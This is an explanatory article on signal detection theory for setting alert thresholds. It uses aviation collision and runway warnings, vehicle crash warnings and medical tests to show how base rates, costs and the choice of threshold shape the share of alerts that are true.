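# Setting Alert Thresholds: Signal Detection Theory and Base Rates

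## Alerts, thresholds and the four possible outcomes

An alerting system monitors a process for a hazard and warns a person when the evidence of that hazard passes a set level, called the threshold. Smoke detectors, hospital monitors and airliner collision warnings all work this way. Their evidence is imperfect, so they sometimes warn when there is no hazard and sometimes miss a real one. Signal detection theory, a body of statistics that grew out of radar engineering, describes how often each mistake will happen, given the quality of the evidence and where the threshold is set.

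One example of an alert system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in airliner cockpits. According to the introduction to TCAS II on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, the unit interrogates transponders on nearby aircraft by radio and uses their replies to work out each aircraft's range, bearing and altitude. It does this every five seconds for distant traffic and every second as an aircraft nears the region where an alert may be necessary. The pilots may first get a traffic advisory, which helps them find the other aircraft by eye. If the threat becomes more serious, they get a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. When the unit has no reliable bearing, it displays a line of text such as "RA 4.5 +12", meaning a resolution advisory against an aircraft 4.5 nautical miles away and 1,200 feet higher.

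Each of those numbers contains error. Replies from several aircraft can overlap and garble one another, signals can arrive by more than one path, and the altitude is whatever the other aircraft's transponder reports. Sometimes the warning system itself is at fault. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, from the UN aviation agency ICAO, includes a provision against false resolution advisories, which the current version of TCAS sometimes generates when it switches from passive listening to active interrogation.

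Even perfect measurements would not remove the difficulty, because a collision warning depends on predicting what the aircraft will do. Hansman's MIT lecture slides, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, separate uncertainty about where the aircraft are now from uncertainty about where they will go. For example, the other pilot may be about to level off. If the system alerts early, the crew would often have avoided the hazard anyway, but if it waits until the danger is clear, the alert may come too late to prevent an accident.

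### Counting right and wrong decisions

The examples from here on use an imaginary system that watches a million encounters between aircraft, of which 100 are truly hazardous. It alerts on 99% of the hazardous encounters and 1% of the harmless ones. Every encounter falls into one of four cells.

| | Hazard present (100) | No hazard (999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit: 99 | False alarm: 9,999 |
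| **No alert** | Miss: 1 | Correct rejection: 989,901 |

Two proportions, one from each column of the table, summarize the system's skill. The hit rate, H, is the share of real hazards on which the system alerts, here 99/100 = 0.99. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless cases on which it alerts, here 9,999/999,900 = 0.01. The other two cells add no new information, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct rejections is 1 − F. Medical writers call H the sensitivity or the true-positive rate. F is a share of harmless cases, though it is easy to misread as the share of alerts that are false. The share of alerts that are true comes from the top row and depends heavily on how rare the hazard is.

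Keeping two numbers is useful because the simpler score, the percentage of correct decisions, can be misleading when events are rare. *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) traces this score back to an evaluation of tornado forecasts in 1884. A year later, a critic pointed out that a forecaster can score very well by never predicting a rare event. The imaginary system makes the right decision in 990,000 encounters out of a million, or 99.0%, while a system that never alerted would be right 99.99% of the time.

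### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory represents the evidence in each case as a single number, which is higher when a hazard is more likely. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with hypothetical eye pressure readings used to diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease. The readings range from 0 to 40 units in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Plotting how often each reading occurs in each group gives two overlapping humps, and a threshold is a vertical line through them.

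```
              harmless    threshold   hazardous
                 .-.          |          .-.
              /       \       |       /       \
           /             \    |    /             \
        /                   \ | /                   \
    /                       / | \                       \
------------------------------------------------------------> evidence
           no alert           |           alert
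```

H is the share of the right-hand hump that lies to the right of the line, and F is the share of the left-hand hump that does. As long as the humps stay where they are, moving the line left raises both and moving it right lowers both, so improving one worsens the other.

How far apart the humps lie is a separate matter from where the line goes, and discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures it. Suppose that both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves with a standard deviation of 1, the harmless one centred on 0 and the hazardous one centred on d′. Put the threshold at c. Let z(P) stand for the point on a standard normal curve with a share P of the area to its left. The area of the harmless curve beyond c is F, which gives c = −z(F). The area of the hazardous curve beyond c is H, which gives d′ − c = z(H). Eliminating c leaves

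d′ = z(H) − z(F).

For the imaginary system z(0.99) is 2.33 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so d′ is about 4.65. The hazardous encounters produce evidence that averages more than four and a half standard deviations above the harmless ones. (Swets writes the formula with the two terms the other way round, because he measures z from the opposite tail.)

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is under a hazard than under a harmless case. On the diagram, it is the height of the right-hand curve divided by the height of the left-hand one. In the glaucoma illustration, it is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about one half at a pressure of 20. For two normal curves of equal width, the ratio at evidence x is exp(d′x − d′²/2), which rises from left to right. The imaginary system's threshold is at 2.33, midway between the centres of the curves, where the ratio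 is exactly 1.

The likelihood ratio also lets the diagram represent evidence with many parts. A collision warning, for example, depends on range, altitude and rates of change. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a combination of readings when there is a hazard, divided by its probability when there is none, so it puts every combination on a single scale.

### A new threshold or better evidence

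Plot H against F for every possible threshold and the points form a curve, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. It starts at the lower left, where a very strict threshold yields almost no alerts of any kind, and bends up to the upper right, where the system alerts on nearly everything. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold that produced the point. Here are four thresholds on the one curve with d′ = 4.65, which assumes normal curves of equal width:

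| Threshold (standard deviations above the harmless average) | F | H | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| 2.33 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3.09 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 35 |
| 3.72 | 0.0001 | 0.82 | 650 |

Going from the second row to the last cuts false alarms per million encounters from 9,999 to about 100 and raises misses from 1 to about 18. The best row depends on how rare the hazard is and how serious each kind of error is, and d′ measures neither.

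Swets and colleagues make the same point for mammography, with weaker evidence. With a threshold set at a 5% probability of cancer, H might be 0.80 and F 0.20. If radiologists lower the threshold to 2%, H becomes 0.95 and F becomes 0.50, so they find 15 more of every 100 cancers and send 30 more of every 100 healthy women for further examination. A radiologist using the 2% threshold looks far more vigilant than one using the 5% threshold, but d′ is 1.64 for the first and 1.68 for the second, so they distinguish women with cancer from healthy women about equally well and differ mainly in the threshold they chose.

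To get a better trade-off between H and F, a designer has to move to a higher ROC curve. Suppose an airline wants the imaginary system's F to fall to 0.001 with H still at 0.99. That needs a d′ of 2.33 + 3.09, or about 5.4. Adjusting the existing system's threshold can't raise d′, so the signal and noise distributions must overlap less. In medicine, statistical prediction rules can reduce the overlap by combining several findings with suitable weights. In terrain warning, designers added a stored map of the ground to the basic system's height measurement. Averaging repeated readings also helps if their errors are independent, but in a cockpit it leaves the pilot less time to respond.

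People arguing about alerts often confuse these two remedies. When a system "cries wolf", the problem may be its threshold, which someone can change in an afternoon, or its evidence, which may take new sensors and years of work to improve. An observed pair of H and F isn't enough to tell which without some idea of the curve it lies on.

### From radar to diagnosis

Engineers first met the problem in the radar work of the 1940s, when operators had to decide whether a blip on the screen was an aircraft or noise. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out the mathematical theory in 1954, treating "noise alone" and "signal plus noise" as two statistical hypotheses. In the same year, Tanner and Swets applied it to people trying to see faint lights. Their work challenged the older idea that the senses have a fixed threshold below which nothing registers. People could shift their criterion for reporting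 a light, and the theory let experimenters distinguish such a shift from a change in acuity. Green and Swets's 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became a standard reference.

Swets then applied the method outside the laboratory, first to systems that search libraries for relevant documents and later to medical imaging, weather forecasts, aptitude tests and lie detection. In each field, as in psychology, it separated accuracy from the choice of criterion. This separation matters for anyone who watches a screen for rare events. Observers on long watches report fewer signals as time passes, and Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, cites work which found that this decline often reflects a stricter criterion rather than duller perception.

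### What the model assumes, and what real curves look like

The textbook version of signal detection theory assumes that the world is in one of two states, hazard or no hazard, and that each decision is a separate trial. It also assumes that discriminability stays the same wherever the threshold is set, and that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, one for each state.

Cockpit warnings fit the first two poorly. Whether an encounter is a hazard depends partly on what both crews do next, so "hazard present" is not a fixed fact. For this reason, Hansman considers the simple ROC approach valid for threats inside the aircraft, such as an engine fire or low oil pressure, but for traffic, terrain and weather he prefers a curve that includes the whole system and the human response (the system operating characteristic). The analyst must also decide what counts as a trial. TCAS updates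 a close aircraft's track every second, and an F of 0.01 per encounter is very different from an F of 0.01 per second, so any quoted false-alarm rate needs its unit.

Swets checked the equal-width assumption against data. When both axes of the ROC graph are in z units, the equal-width model predicts a straight line with a slope of 1. Curves from perception, memory and five practical fields fit straight lines well, but their slopes mostly ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5. The slope equals the standard deviation of the evidence in harmless cases divided by that in hazardous ones, so a slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more in hazardous cases. The table gives some of his examples, along with the area under each curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

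| Task | Slope | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Brain lesions, computed tomography | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Brain lesions, radionuclide scan | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Abnormal cells, cervical screening | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| Rain forecasts, Chicago | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Tornado forecasts | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The amount of evidence behind these lines varies widely, from about 90 reports for the tornado curve to some 17,000 for the rain curve. Swets could partly explain the slopes, since a signal that differs from one occasion to the next adds its own variation, but he admitted that he could not say why brain lesions gave slopes below 1 and abnormal cells gave slopes above 1. The imaginary system, with d′ = 4.65, has an area of about 0.9995, which is better than anything in his collection, so most real detectors of rare events will have worse trouble with false alarms than it does.

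When the signal and noise distributions have unequal widths, d′ is unreliable as a single measure of a system's accuracy. On one theoretical ROC curve of this kind, Swets found that the calculated d′ fell from about 2.7 at the strict end to about 1.3 at the lenient end, though the evidence had not changed. He therefore preferred to use the area under a fitted line whose slope is free to vary. He also advised that finding the best threshold requires measuring the system's own ROC curve, because nobody can predict the slope in advance.

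Performance is hardest to measure at the very small F that a rare hazard calls for. Such an F lies far out in the tail of the harmless curve, and Swets noted that experiments seldom include enough observations to estimate such extreme probabilities precisely. The choice of model then matters a great deal, even though Swets judged the logistic and normal curves indistinguishable for most practical purposes. Suppose each model is fitted to the imaginary system's one known point, H = 0.99 and F = 0.01, and a stricter threshold then lowers F to 0.0001. The normal model predicts that the system will still catch 82% of hazards, while the logistic model predicts 50%. Only a test at that threshold can decide between them, and testers would need about 100,000 harmless encounters to see even ten false alarms.

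## Base rates and the share of alerts that are true

A pilot who hears a collision warning wants to know how likely it is that the hazard is real. H and F don't give that probability, because each describes one column of the table of outcomes, and an alert can fall in either column of the top row. The share of alerts that are true is the positive predictive value, or PPV. To calculate it, a designer also needs the base rate, p, the share of all monitored cases that are real hazards. For the imaginary system, p is 100 in a million, or 0.0001.

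A share p of all cases are hazardous, and the system alerts on a share H of those, so true alerts make up pH of all cases. The remaining 1 − p are harmless, and the system alerts on a share F of them, which adds (1 − p)F false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to an alert. The imaginary system issues 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so the PPV is 99/10,098, or just under 1%, and about one alert in 102 is true. A pilot with 1,000 such encounters a year would get about ten false alerts a year and about one true alert every ten years.

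The arithmetic is easier to do mentally with odds. The odds of a hazard after an alert are the odds before it multiplied by H/F. Here the odds before the alert are 1 to 9,999 and H/F is 99, so the odds afterwards are 1 to 101. The factor of 99 is the likelihood ratio of the alert alone, averaged over all the evidence beyond the threshold. Evidence that only just reaches the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds.

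An alert that is false 99 times in 100 can still carry a lot of information. This one raises the probability of a hazard from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 102. Silence lowers the probability to about 1 in a million, since only one of the 989,902 silent encounters is hazardous.

### How PPV falls as hazards become rarer

The table keeps H at 0.99 and F at 0.01 and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | True alerts per million cases | False alerts per million cases | PPV |
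|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

From the third row down, the number of false alerts hardly changes because nearly every case is harmless, while the number of true alerts falls in proportion to the base rate. When hazards are much rarer than F, PPV is roughly pH/F. Catching all 100 hazards instead of 99 would raise the imaginary system's PPV only from 0.98% to 0.99%, whereas halving F would nearly double it.

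Tests can easily hide a low PPV. Developers typically test detection systems on known conflicts that occur often, as Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari (2002) point out in *Framework for Evaluation of Human-System Issues with ASDE-X and Related Surface Safety Systems*, their white paper on preventing runway accidents. If half the test cases were hazardous, the imaginary system would have a PPV of 99% in testing but 1% in service, with the same settings.

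The best-known worked example is a device that warns drivers of an impending crash. Engineers already had cheap, reliable radars and accurate algorithms for particular crash types, such as rear-end collisions. But Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would be true. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, gives figures from their analysis. The warning system has a d′ of 4.65, the same as the imaginary system, but a more lenient threshold, with H at 0.999 and F at 0.0594. The base rate is 1 in 1,000.

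A million cases would then contain 1,000 hazards and produce 999 true alerts and about 59,300 false ones. About one alert in 60 is true, a PPV of 1.66%. (The National Research Council gives "1 in 59" and 0.0168, which are the odds of a true alert against a false one. Odds and PPV are nearly equal when PPV is small, but even odds correspond to a PPV of 50%.) At the imaginary system's stricter threshold, the same cases would produce 990 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so one alert in 11 would be true. The lenient threshold catches nine more hazards and adds about 49,000 false alerts, or roughly 5,500 for each extra hazard.

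The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an illustrative assumption and is probably too high for cars. Farber and Paley (1993), cited by the National Research Council, estimated that a driver has perhaps one or two rear-end collisions serious enough to report to the police in a lifetime. A driver follows other cars many thousands of times over that period, so the base rate per episode would be well below 1 in 1,000, which would reduce the PPV further.

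### What it takes to make half the alerts true

For half its alerts to be true without giving up any hits, the imaginary system could give only as many false alerts as hits, or 99 among 999,900 harmless encounters. F would have to fall from 0.01 to about 0.0001. The corresponding z is −3.72, so d′ would have to rise from 4.65 to 2.33 + 3.72, or about 6.05. For 80% of alerts to be true, F would have to be about 0.000025 and d′ about 6.4. These values are very demanding, since even the best detector in Swets's collection fell well short of the imaginary system's current sensitivity. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because dangerous conditions are rare.

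The designers could instead keep the evidence they have and raise the threshold. Under the normal model with d′ at 4.65, a threshold 3.77 standard deviations above the harmless average makes half the alerts true, but the system then misses 19 of the 100 hazards. Making 80% of the alerts true requires a threshold of 4.14, and the system then misses about 30. Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari suggest that designers who know the base rate could set a system's parameters so that PPV is at least 0.8, but they warn that this may raise the miss rate unacceptably, as it clearly would in this example.

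Even those figures assume normal curves. If the evidence instead follows logistic curves fitted to the imaginary system's H and F, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 99 × 99, or 9,801, however extreme the evidence. The odds before an alert are 1 to 9,999, so the odds after one stay below even, and no threshold would make half the alerts true. Thresholds that came close would miss nearly every hazard. Under the normal model, the ratio grows without limit, so a high enough threshold can reach any PPV, but raising the threshold misses more hazards.

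A very high PPV may also be the wrong goal. Farber and Paley pointed out that if a car's system never gave a false alarm, the driver would first hear it just before a crash and might not respond promptly to something so unfamiliar. They speculated, without experimental evidence, that an ideal system might also warn when a collision was possible but the driver would probably avoid it. The National Research Council advised designers to consider the base rate as well as the threshold, and said that telling users to expect false alarms might protect their trust in the system.

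### How rare the hazards are in aviation

Aviation's worst events are much rarer than 1 in 10,000. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate of mid-air collisions involving jet transports at about one every 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so that rate means one collision every eight or nine years. Since 1970 the risk has fallen nearly 100-fold while traffic has grown eightfold.

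That rate counts only the collisions that happened despite the warnings, so it understates the base rate for a collision warning. Suppose there would be ten times as many collisions without warnings, or one in 65 million flight hours. A warning that sounded falsely once in 1,000 flight hours would then give about 65,000 false alerts for every true one. For half the alerts to be true, the world fleet could have little more than one false alert a year.

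For runway alerts, the base rate depends heavily on which event counts as the hazard. Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari cite 1,369 runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway where it should not be, at US airports with control towers from 1997 to 2000. Three of them ended in accidents. The airports handled about 266 million operations, which gives about one incursion per 194,000 operations and one accident per 89 million. They then imagine a system that misses only one potential collision in 1,000 and has an F of 0.001. Treating incursions as the hazard, with a base rate of five per million operations, they calculate that the system would give 1,005 alerts per million operations, of which five would be true. If F were ten times lower, there would still be 105 alerts for the same five incursions.

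The results would look far worse if they had defined the hazard as an accident, with nearly 9,000 false alerts per accident even at the lower F. Most incursions end harmlessly, with about 455 for each accident, but a controller would want to know about many of them. A PPV is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of the hazard.

### Two different "false-alarm rates"

The share of alerts that are false is 1 − PPV, which weather forecasters call the false alarm ratio and statisticians call the false discovery rate. It is the number of false alerts divided by all alerts, whereas F is the same number divided by all harmless cases. For the imaginary system, F is 1% and the share of alerts that are false is 99%.

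Both quantities are called the "false-alarm rate", so a buyer told that a system has "a 1% false-alarm rate" cannot tell which is meant. If it means that 1% of alerts are false, and the system detects 99 of the 100 hazards, there is one false alert in the million encounters. F would then be about one in a million and d′ about 7.1. If it means instead that 1% of encounters without a hazard trigger an alert, there are roughly 10,000 times as many false alerts.

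The confusion may have affected some published figures for air traffic control. The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead for controllers handling en route traffic. Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari reproduce a graph of its PPV at base rates from 1 conflict in 10 cases to 1 in 1,000. The graph's three curves use different false-alarm values, one each from a group at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), from MITRE, which developed the tool, and from the system's specification. PPV falls along every curve as conflicts become rarer. The highest PPV on any curve is 0.18, or fewer than one true alert in five.

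That number looks odd when put back into the formula. PPV is highest where conflicts are most common, at a base rate of 1 in 10. If URET detects every conflict, a PPV of 0.18 there implies an F of about 0.5. URET would be alerting on half of all harmless cases, and an alert would only double the odds of a conflict. This is hard to reconcile with the tool's history. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control*, a 1998 review by the auditors of the US Congress, the FAA first deployed URET at its Indianapolis centre in January 1996, and in April 1997 its managers decided, based on that experience, to acquire a deployable version.

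One possible explanation is that some of the inputs were shares of alerts that were false, which the analysis then used as if they were F. In that case, the correction for rare conflicts would have counted the same false alerts against the tool twice. Another is that the testers counted only pairs of aircraft that nearly came into conflict as harmless cases, which would give a genuinely high F. GAO found no clear industry or government standards for evaluating such prototypes, so different evaluators could easily have counted differently. Under either explanation, PPV still falls with the base rate, as the graph shows, but the graph's 0.18 is a weak basis for judging how often URET's alerts were right.

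### Per second, per encounter or per flight

A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, because a system that checks repeatedly has many chances to be wrong. If each look at a harmless situation has a probability F of triggering an alert, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alert in n looks is

1 − (1 − F)^n.

Suppose the imaginary system looks once a second for a minute, as TCAS does with close traffic, and its F of 0.01 applies to each look instead of each encounter. The probability of a false alert in a harmless encounter becomes 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. A million encounters would produce about 453,000 false alerts, and about one alert in 4,500 would be true, compared with one in 102 before. The designers would need an F of about 0.00017 per look to keep F at 0.01 for the whole minute.

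Successive errors are usually not independent. Katz and colleagues note that errors in a collision avoidance system's estimates of another aircraft's bearing persist over time. If one bad measurement carries over into every later look, all 60 looks succeed or fail together and the rate per encounter stays at 1%. A real system's rate falls somewhere between 1% and 45%, and finding it requires testing the system on whole encounters.

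Designers can reduce false alerts from independent errors by requiring two alerting looks in a row. If each look has an independent 1% chance of a false alert, the chance of two consecutive false ones at some point in the minute is about 0.6%. This rule delays alerts by a second and makes missing a brief hazard somewhat more likely. It removes almost none of the false alerts caused by persistent errors.

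The PPV implied by a false-alarm probability depends heavily on the unit to which that probability applies. The specification for ASDE-X, a surveillance system that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the airport surface, requires a probability of at least 0.9 of detecting a target and a false-alarm probability of at most one in a million, which Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari convert to a d′ above 6. Assume, generously, that the system could recognize a runway incursion as well as it detects an object. If the false-alarm figure applied to a whole takeoff or landing, a million operations with five incursions would produce 4.5 true alerts and one false one, a PPV of 82%. If it applied to each of 60 independent looks per operation, there would be about 60 false alerts, and PPV would be about 8% even if the repeated looks caught all five incursions. Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari treat detecting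 an object and detecting an unsafe state as separate problems, and the second is harder because an aircraft waiting safely at a runway's edge can roll onto it within seconds.

Counting alerts per flight hour avoids some of these difficulties, because PPV is the rate of true alerts divided by the rate of all alerts, whatever the system counts as a look or an encounter. Analysts still have to decide whether an alert that stops and restarts is one alert or two.

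### Why skilled operators get fewer true alerts

In many systems, the person who receives the alerts also influences the base rate. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings*, argued that operators' actions change how often the events that should trigger a warning occur, and therefore change the warning's predictive value. They worked this out for a two-state warning and then demonstrated it in an experiment in which people controlled a simulated process. In general, better operators receive warnings with lower diagnostic value.

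Suppose that, with the imaginary system, 100 encounters in a million become hazardous if nobody intervenes early. An inattentive crew lets all 100 develop and gets 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, for a PPV of about 1%. A skilled crew notices 90 of them early and makes a small correction before the system would alert. The remaining ten hazards give about ten true alerts, while false alerts stay at around 10,000. The skilled crew's PPV is about 0.1%, even though both crews have the same equipment with the same H and F.

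An airline can't judge its warning system by the share of its recorded alerts that were true (the positive predictive value, or PPV) without knowing how well its crews fly, because a low PPV may partly reflect good flying. If it compared two crews, it might find that the safer one had the lower PPV. The skilled crew also has the most reason to distrust the system, since only one in 1,000 of its alerts is real.

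The base rate can also fall across a whole industry. Katz and colleagues describe collision avoidance as the last of several layers, after airspace design, flight planning and air traffic control. Each improvement to an earlier layer removes hazards that the last one would have detected, but does little to reduce its false alerts. Better air traffic control contributed to the hundredfold fall in collision risk since 1970, and that part of the fall lowered the base rate for collision warnings. Another part probably came from the warnings themselves, which does not lower their base rate.

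The hit rate, H, may also change. The hazards that a skilled crew or a good controller fails to prevent are likely to be the sudden ones, such as an aircraft that levels off and then unexpectedly climbs again, and these give the system the least evidence in advance. A hit rate measured on all the hazards that could have developed may therefore overstate the share of the remaining ones that the system will detect.

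## Weighing missed hazards against false alerts

A collision warning that is wrong 99 times in 100 may have a badly placed threshold or one that is about right, depending on how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to give a false alert. Once a designer estimates this as a number, they can use signal detection theory to find the threshold that causes the least total harm from misses and false alerts.

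### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

The net cost of a miss, C_M, is how much worse the outcome is when the system stays silent about a hazard than when it alerts. The net cost of a false alert, C_FA, is how much worse it is to alert in a harmless case than to stay silent. An unneeded climb, for example, burns fuel and may disrupt other traffic.

Take one particular reading of the evidence, x. Write f₁(x) for its probability under a hazard and f₀(x) for its probability in a harmless case. Of all the cases the system monitors, a share p·f₁(x) are hazardous and produce this reading, and a share (1 − p)·f₀(x) are harmless and produce it. If the system always stays silent at x, the hazardous cases become misses, at an average cost of p·f₁(x)·C_M. If it always alerts at x, the harmless cases become false alerts, at an average cost of (1 − p)·f₀(x)·C_FA. Alerting is therefore cheaper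 when

f₁(x)/f₀(x) > ((1 − p)/p) × (C_FA/C_M).

The left side is the likelihood ratio. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this rule in 1954. Swets and colleagues express it as the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold, because the slope at each point equals the likelihood ratio there. Their version adds the benefit of each correct decision to the cost of the matching error, which produces the same net costs.

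The rule is simpler in terms of q, the probability of a hazard given everything the system has observed. Silence then costs q·C_M on average and an alert costs (1 − q)·C_FA, so the system should alert when

q > C_FA/(C_FA + C_M).

The base rate no longer appears, because q already includes it.

Suppose that a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alert. The imaginary system should then alert when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1 in 1,001. Its base rate is 1 in 10,000, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 10. Under the normal model, the threshold with that ratio is d′/2 + ln(10)/d′, or 2.33 + 0.49 = 2.82 standard deviations above the harmless average. This gives an H of about 0.97 and an F of about 0.0024. At this threshold, the best possible one, the system catches 97 of the 100 hazards and gives about 2,400 false alerts, so its PPV is about 4%.

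If each false alert counts as 1, the weighted errors at this threshold total about 5,700 per million encounters, with a little over 3,300 of that from misses. At the system's original threshold of 2.33, the total is about 11,000, nearly all of it from false alerts. The threshold that makes half the alerts true catches only 81 hazards, and the 19 misses raise the total to about 19,000. Pilots would find that system far more believable, but its total is more than three times that of the best threshold.

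The system alerts when the probability of a hazard is only 0.1%, but the PPV is 4% because many alerts rest on evidence well beyond the threshold. Moving the threshold slightly adds or removes only the weakest alerts, which have about 1 chance in 1,000 of being true. Lowering it from 2.82 to 2.33 catches about 2.4 more hazards and adds 7,600 false alerts. That is more than 3,000 false alerts for each extra hazard, which is too many if a miss is only 1,000 times as bad as a false alert.

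The best threshold for the imaginary system varies widely with the cost of a miss:

| Cost of a miss, in false alerts | Alert when the probability of a hazard exceeds | Hazards caught, of 100 | False alerts per million encounters | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 64 | 8 | 88% |
| 10 | 9% | 80 | 69 | 54% |
| 100 | 1% | 91 | 460 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 97 | 2,400 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
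| 100,000 | 0.001% | 99.8 | 33,500 | 0.3% |

The threshold in the top row gives the highest percentage of correct decisions because it weights the two errors equally, but it misses more than a third of the hazards. The original threshold is best if a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alert, which may well be a reasonable ratio for a mid-air collision.

A detector with a very low PPV can still be worth using. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that the FAA considered in the 1980s. With H at 0.95 and F at 0.05, it would have produced five million false alerts for each true one. If opening a bag costs $20, searching the falsely flagged bags would cost $100 million per bomb found. Stopping a bomb on a full airliner is plausibly worth that much, but screeners would have to open one bag in 20.

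### Rules that do not start from costs

Many designers set thresholds by some other rule. If the system's evidence stays the same, any such rule still picks a point on the same ROC curve, and that point does the least harm on average for some ratio between the harm of a missed hazard and the harm of a false alert. The last column of this table gives that ratio for the imaginary system.

| Rule | Hazards caught, of 100 | False alerts per million encounters | Cost of a miss, in false alerts, that would justify the threshold |
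|---|---|---|---|
| F no higher than 0.001 | 94 | 1,000 | 290 |
| No more than 500 alerts to review | 90 | 410 | 87 |
| At least half the alerts true | 81 | 81 | 12 |
| No more than one missed hazard | 99 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The Neyman-Pearson rule, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, caps F and then makes H as high as possible. They proved that a threshold on the likelihood ratio achieves this, so the rule uses the evidence in the same way as the cost rule. Swets and colleagues suggest it for situations where someone can name the highest tolerable false-alarm rate. It is also useful when nobody knows the base rate, since neither H nor F depends on it. Its weakness is that the cap on F stays the same however rare the hazard is. If hazards became ten times rarer, an F of 0.001 would be justified only if a miss were about 2,900 times as bad as a false alert.

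A review budget makes sense when people with fixed hours examine alerts from a queue. The system ranks cases by likelihood ratio and passes on as many as the staff can handle. With 500 reviews per million encounters, the lowest-ranked case reviewed has about a 1 in 88 chance of being a hazard. A manager can use that figure to decide whether to hire another reviewer, which is probably worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alerts. A review budget works badly in a cockpit, where alerts can't wait in a queue. A team that always fills its quota will also spend quiet days reviewing cases with very weak evidence.

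Requiring a minimum PPV suits alerts that trigger something drastic, such as an automatic shutdown. It also makes some sense if people stop responding to alerts that are usually false, although a designer could count that lost trust as part of C_FA. But the PPV of 0.8 that Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari suggested for runway alerts would be the best setting for the imaginary system only if a miss were about twice as bad as a false alert, and few people would accept that ratio when a miss could mean a collision.

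Under a minimum safety level, a regulator instead fixes the number of hazards that may go undetected, and the designer makes F as low as possible within that limit. This is appealing when designers have no authority to trade lives against inconvenience. It also adapts to the base rate. If hazards became ten times rarer, an H of 0.90 would keep the system within the same limit of one missed hazard per million encounters, with only about 370 false alerts. Buyers can go wrong by specifying H without F. Swets and colleagues observed in 2000 that purchasers of cockpit warnings still commonly did this, asking for a high H, and that manufacturers were willing to comply.

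Regulators can weigh costs too. Maris and Ilyin (2019) apply signal detection theory to the certification of optional aircraft systems, using costs to balance risk against benefit. Their case study is an application for an electronic flight bag, which replaces a crew's paper charts and manuals.

### Thresholds that nobody adjusted

The cost rule has been in textbooks for decades, but people who set thresholds often ignore it. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) argued that many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His two examples were HIV blood tests and inspections for flaws in aircraft structures, and he and his colleagues returned to both in 2000.

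The manufacturers of the HIV tests chose the thresholds when laboratories were using the tests to screen donated blood, and published no reasons. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, and across groups with very different infection rates, from an estimated 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If a missed infection and a false positive were equally harmful in every group, the best threshold would be where the slope of the ROC curve is about 3,000 for the donors and nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

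Two of the tests were about equally accurate but had different thresholds. The more lenient test detected 95% of infections and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected samples, while the stricter one detected 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. At the methadone clinics, the lenient test would produce about five extra false positives for each extra infection it found, which is probably worthwhile. Among low-risk donors, it would produce more than 13,000 for each extra infection. That might still be acceptable for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint and a miss could infect a patient, but it would be hard to defend for diagnosis. Swets and colleagues cite a 1991 calculation for company employees with a base rate of 3 per 1,000. An employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive follow-up test had only a 13% probability of having HIV.

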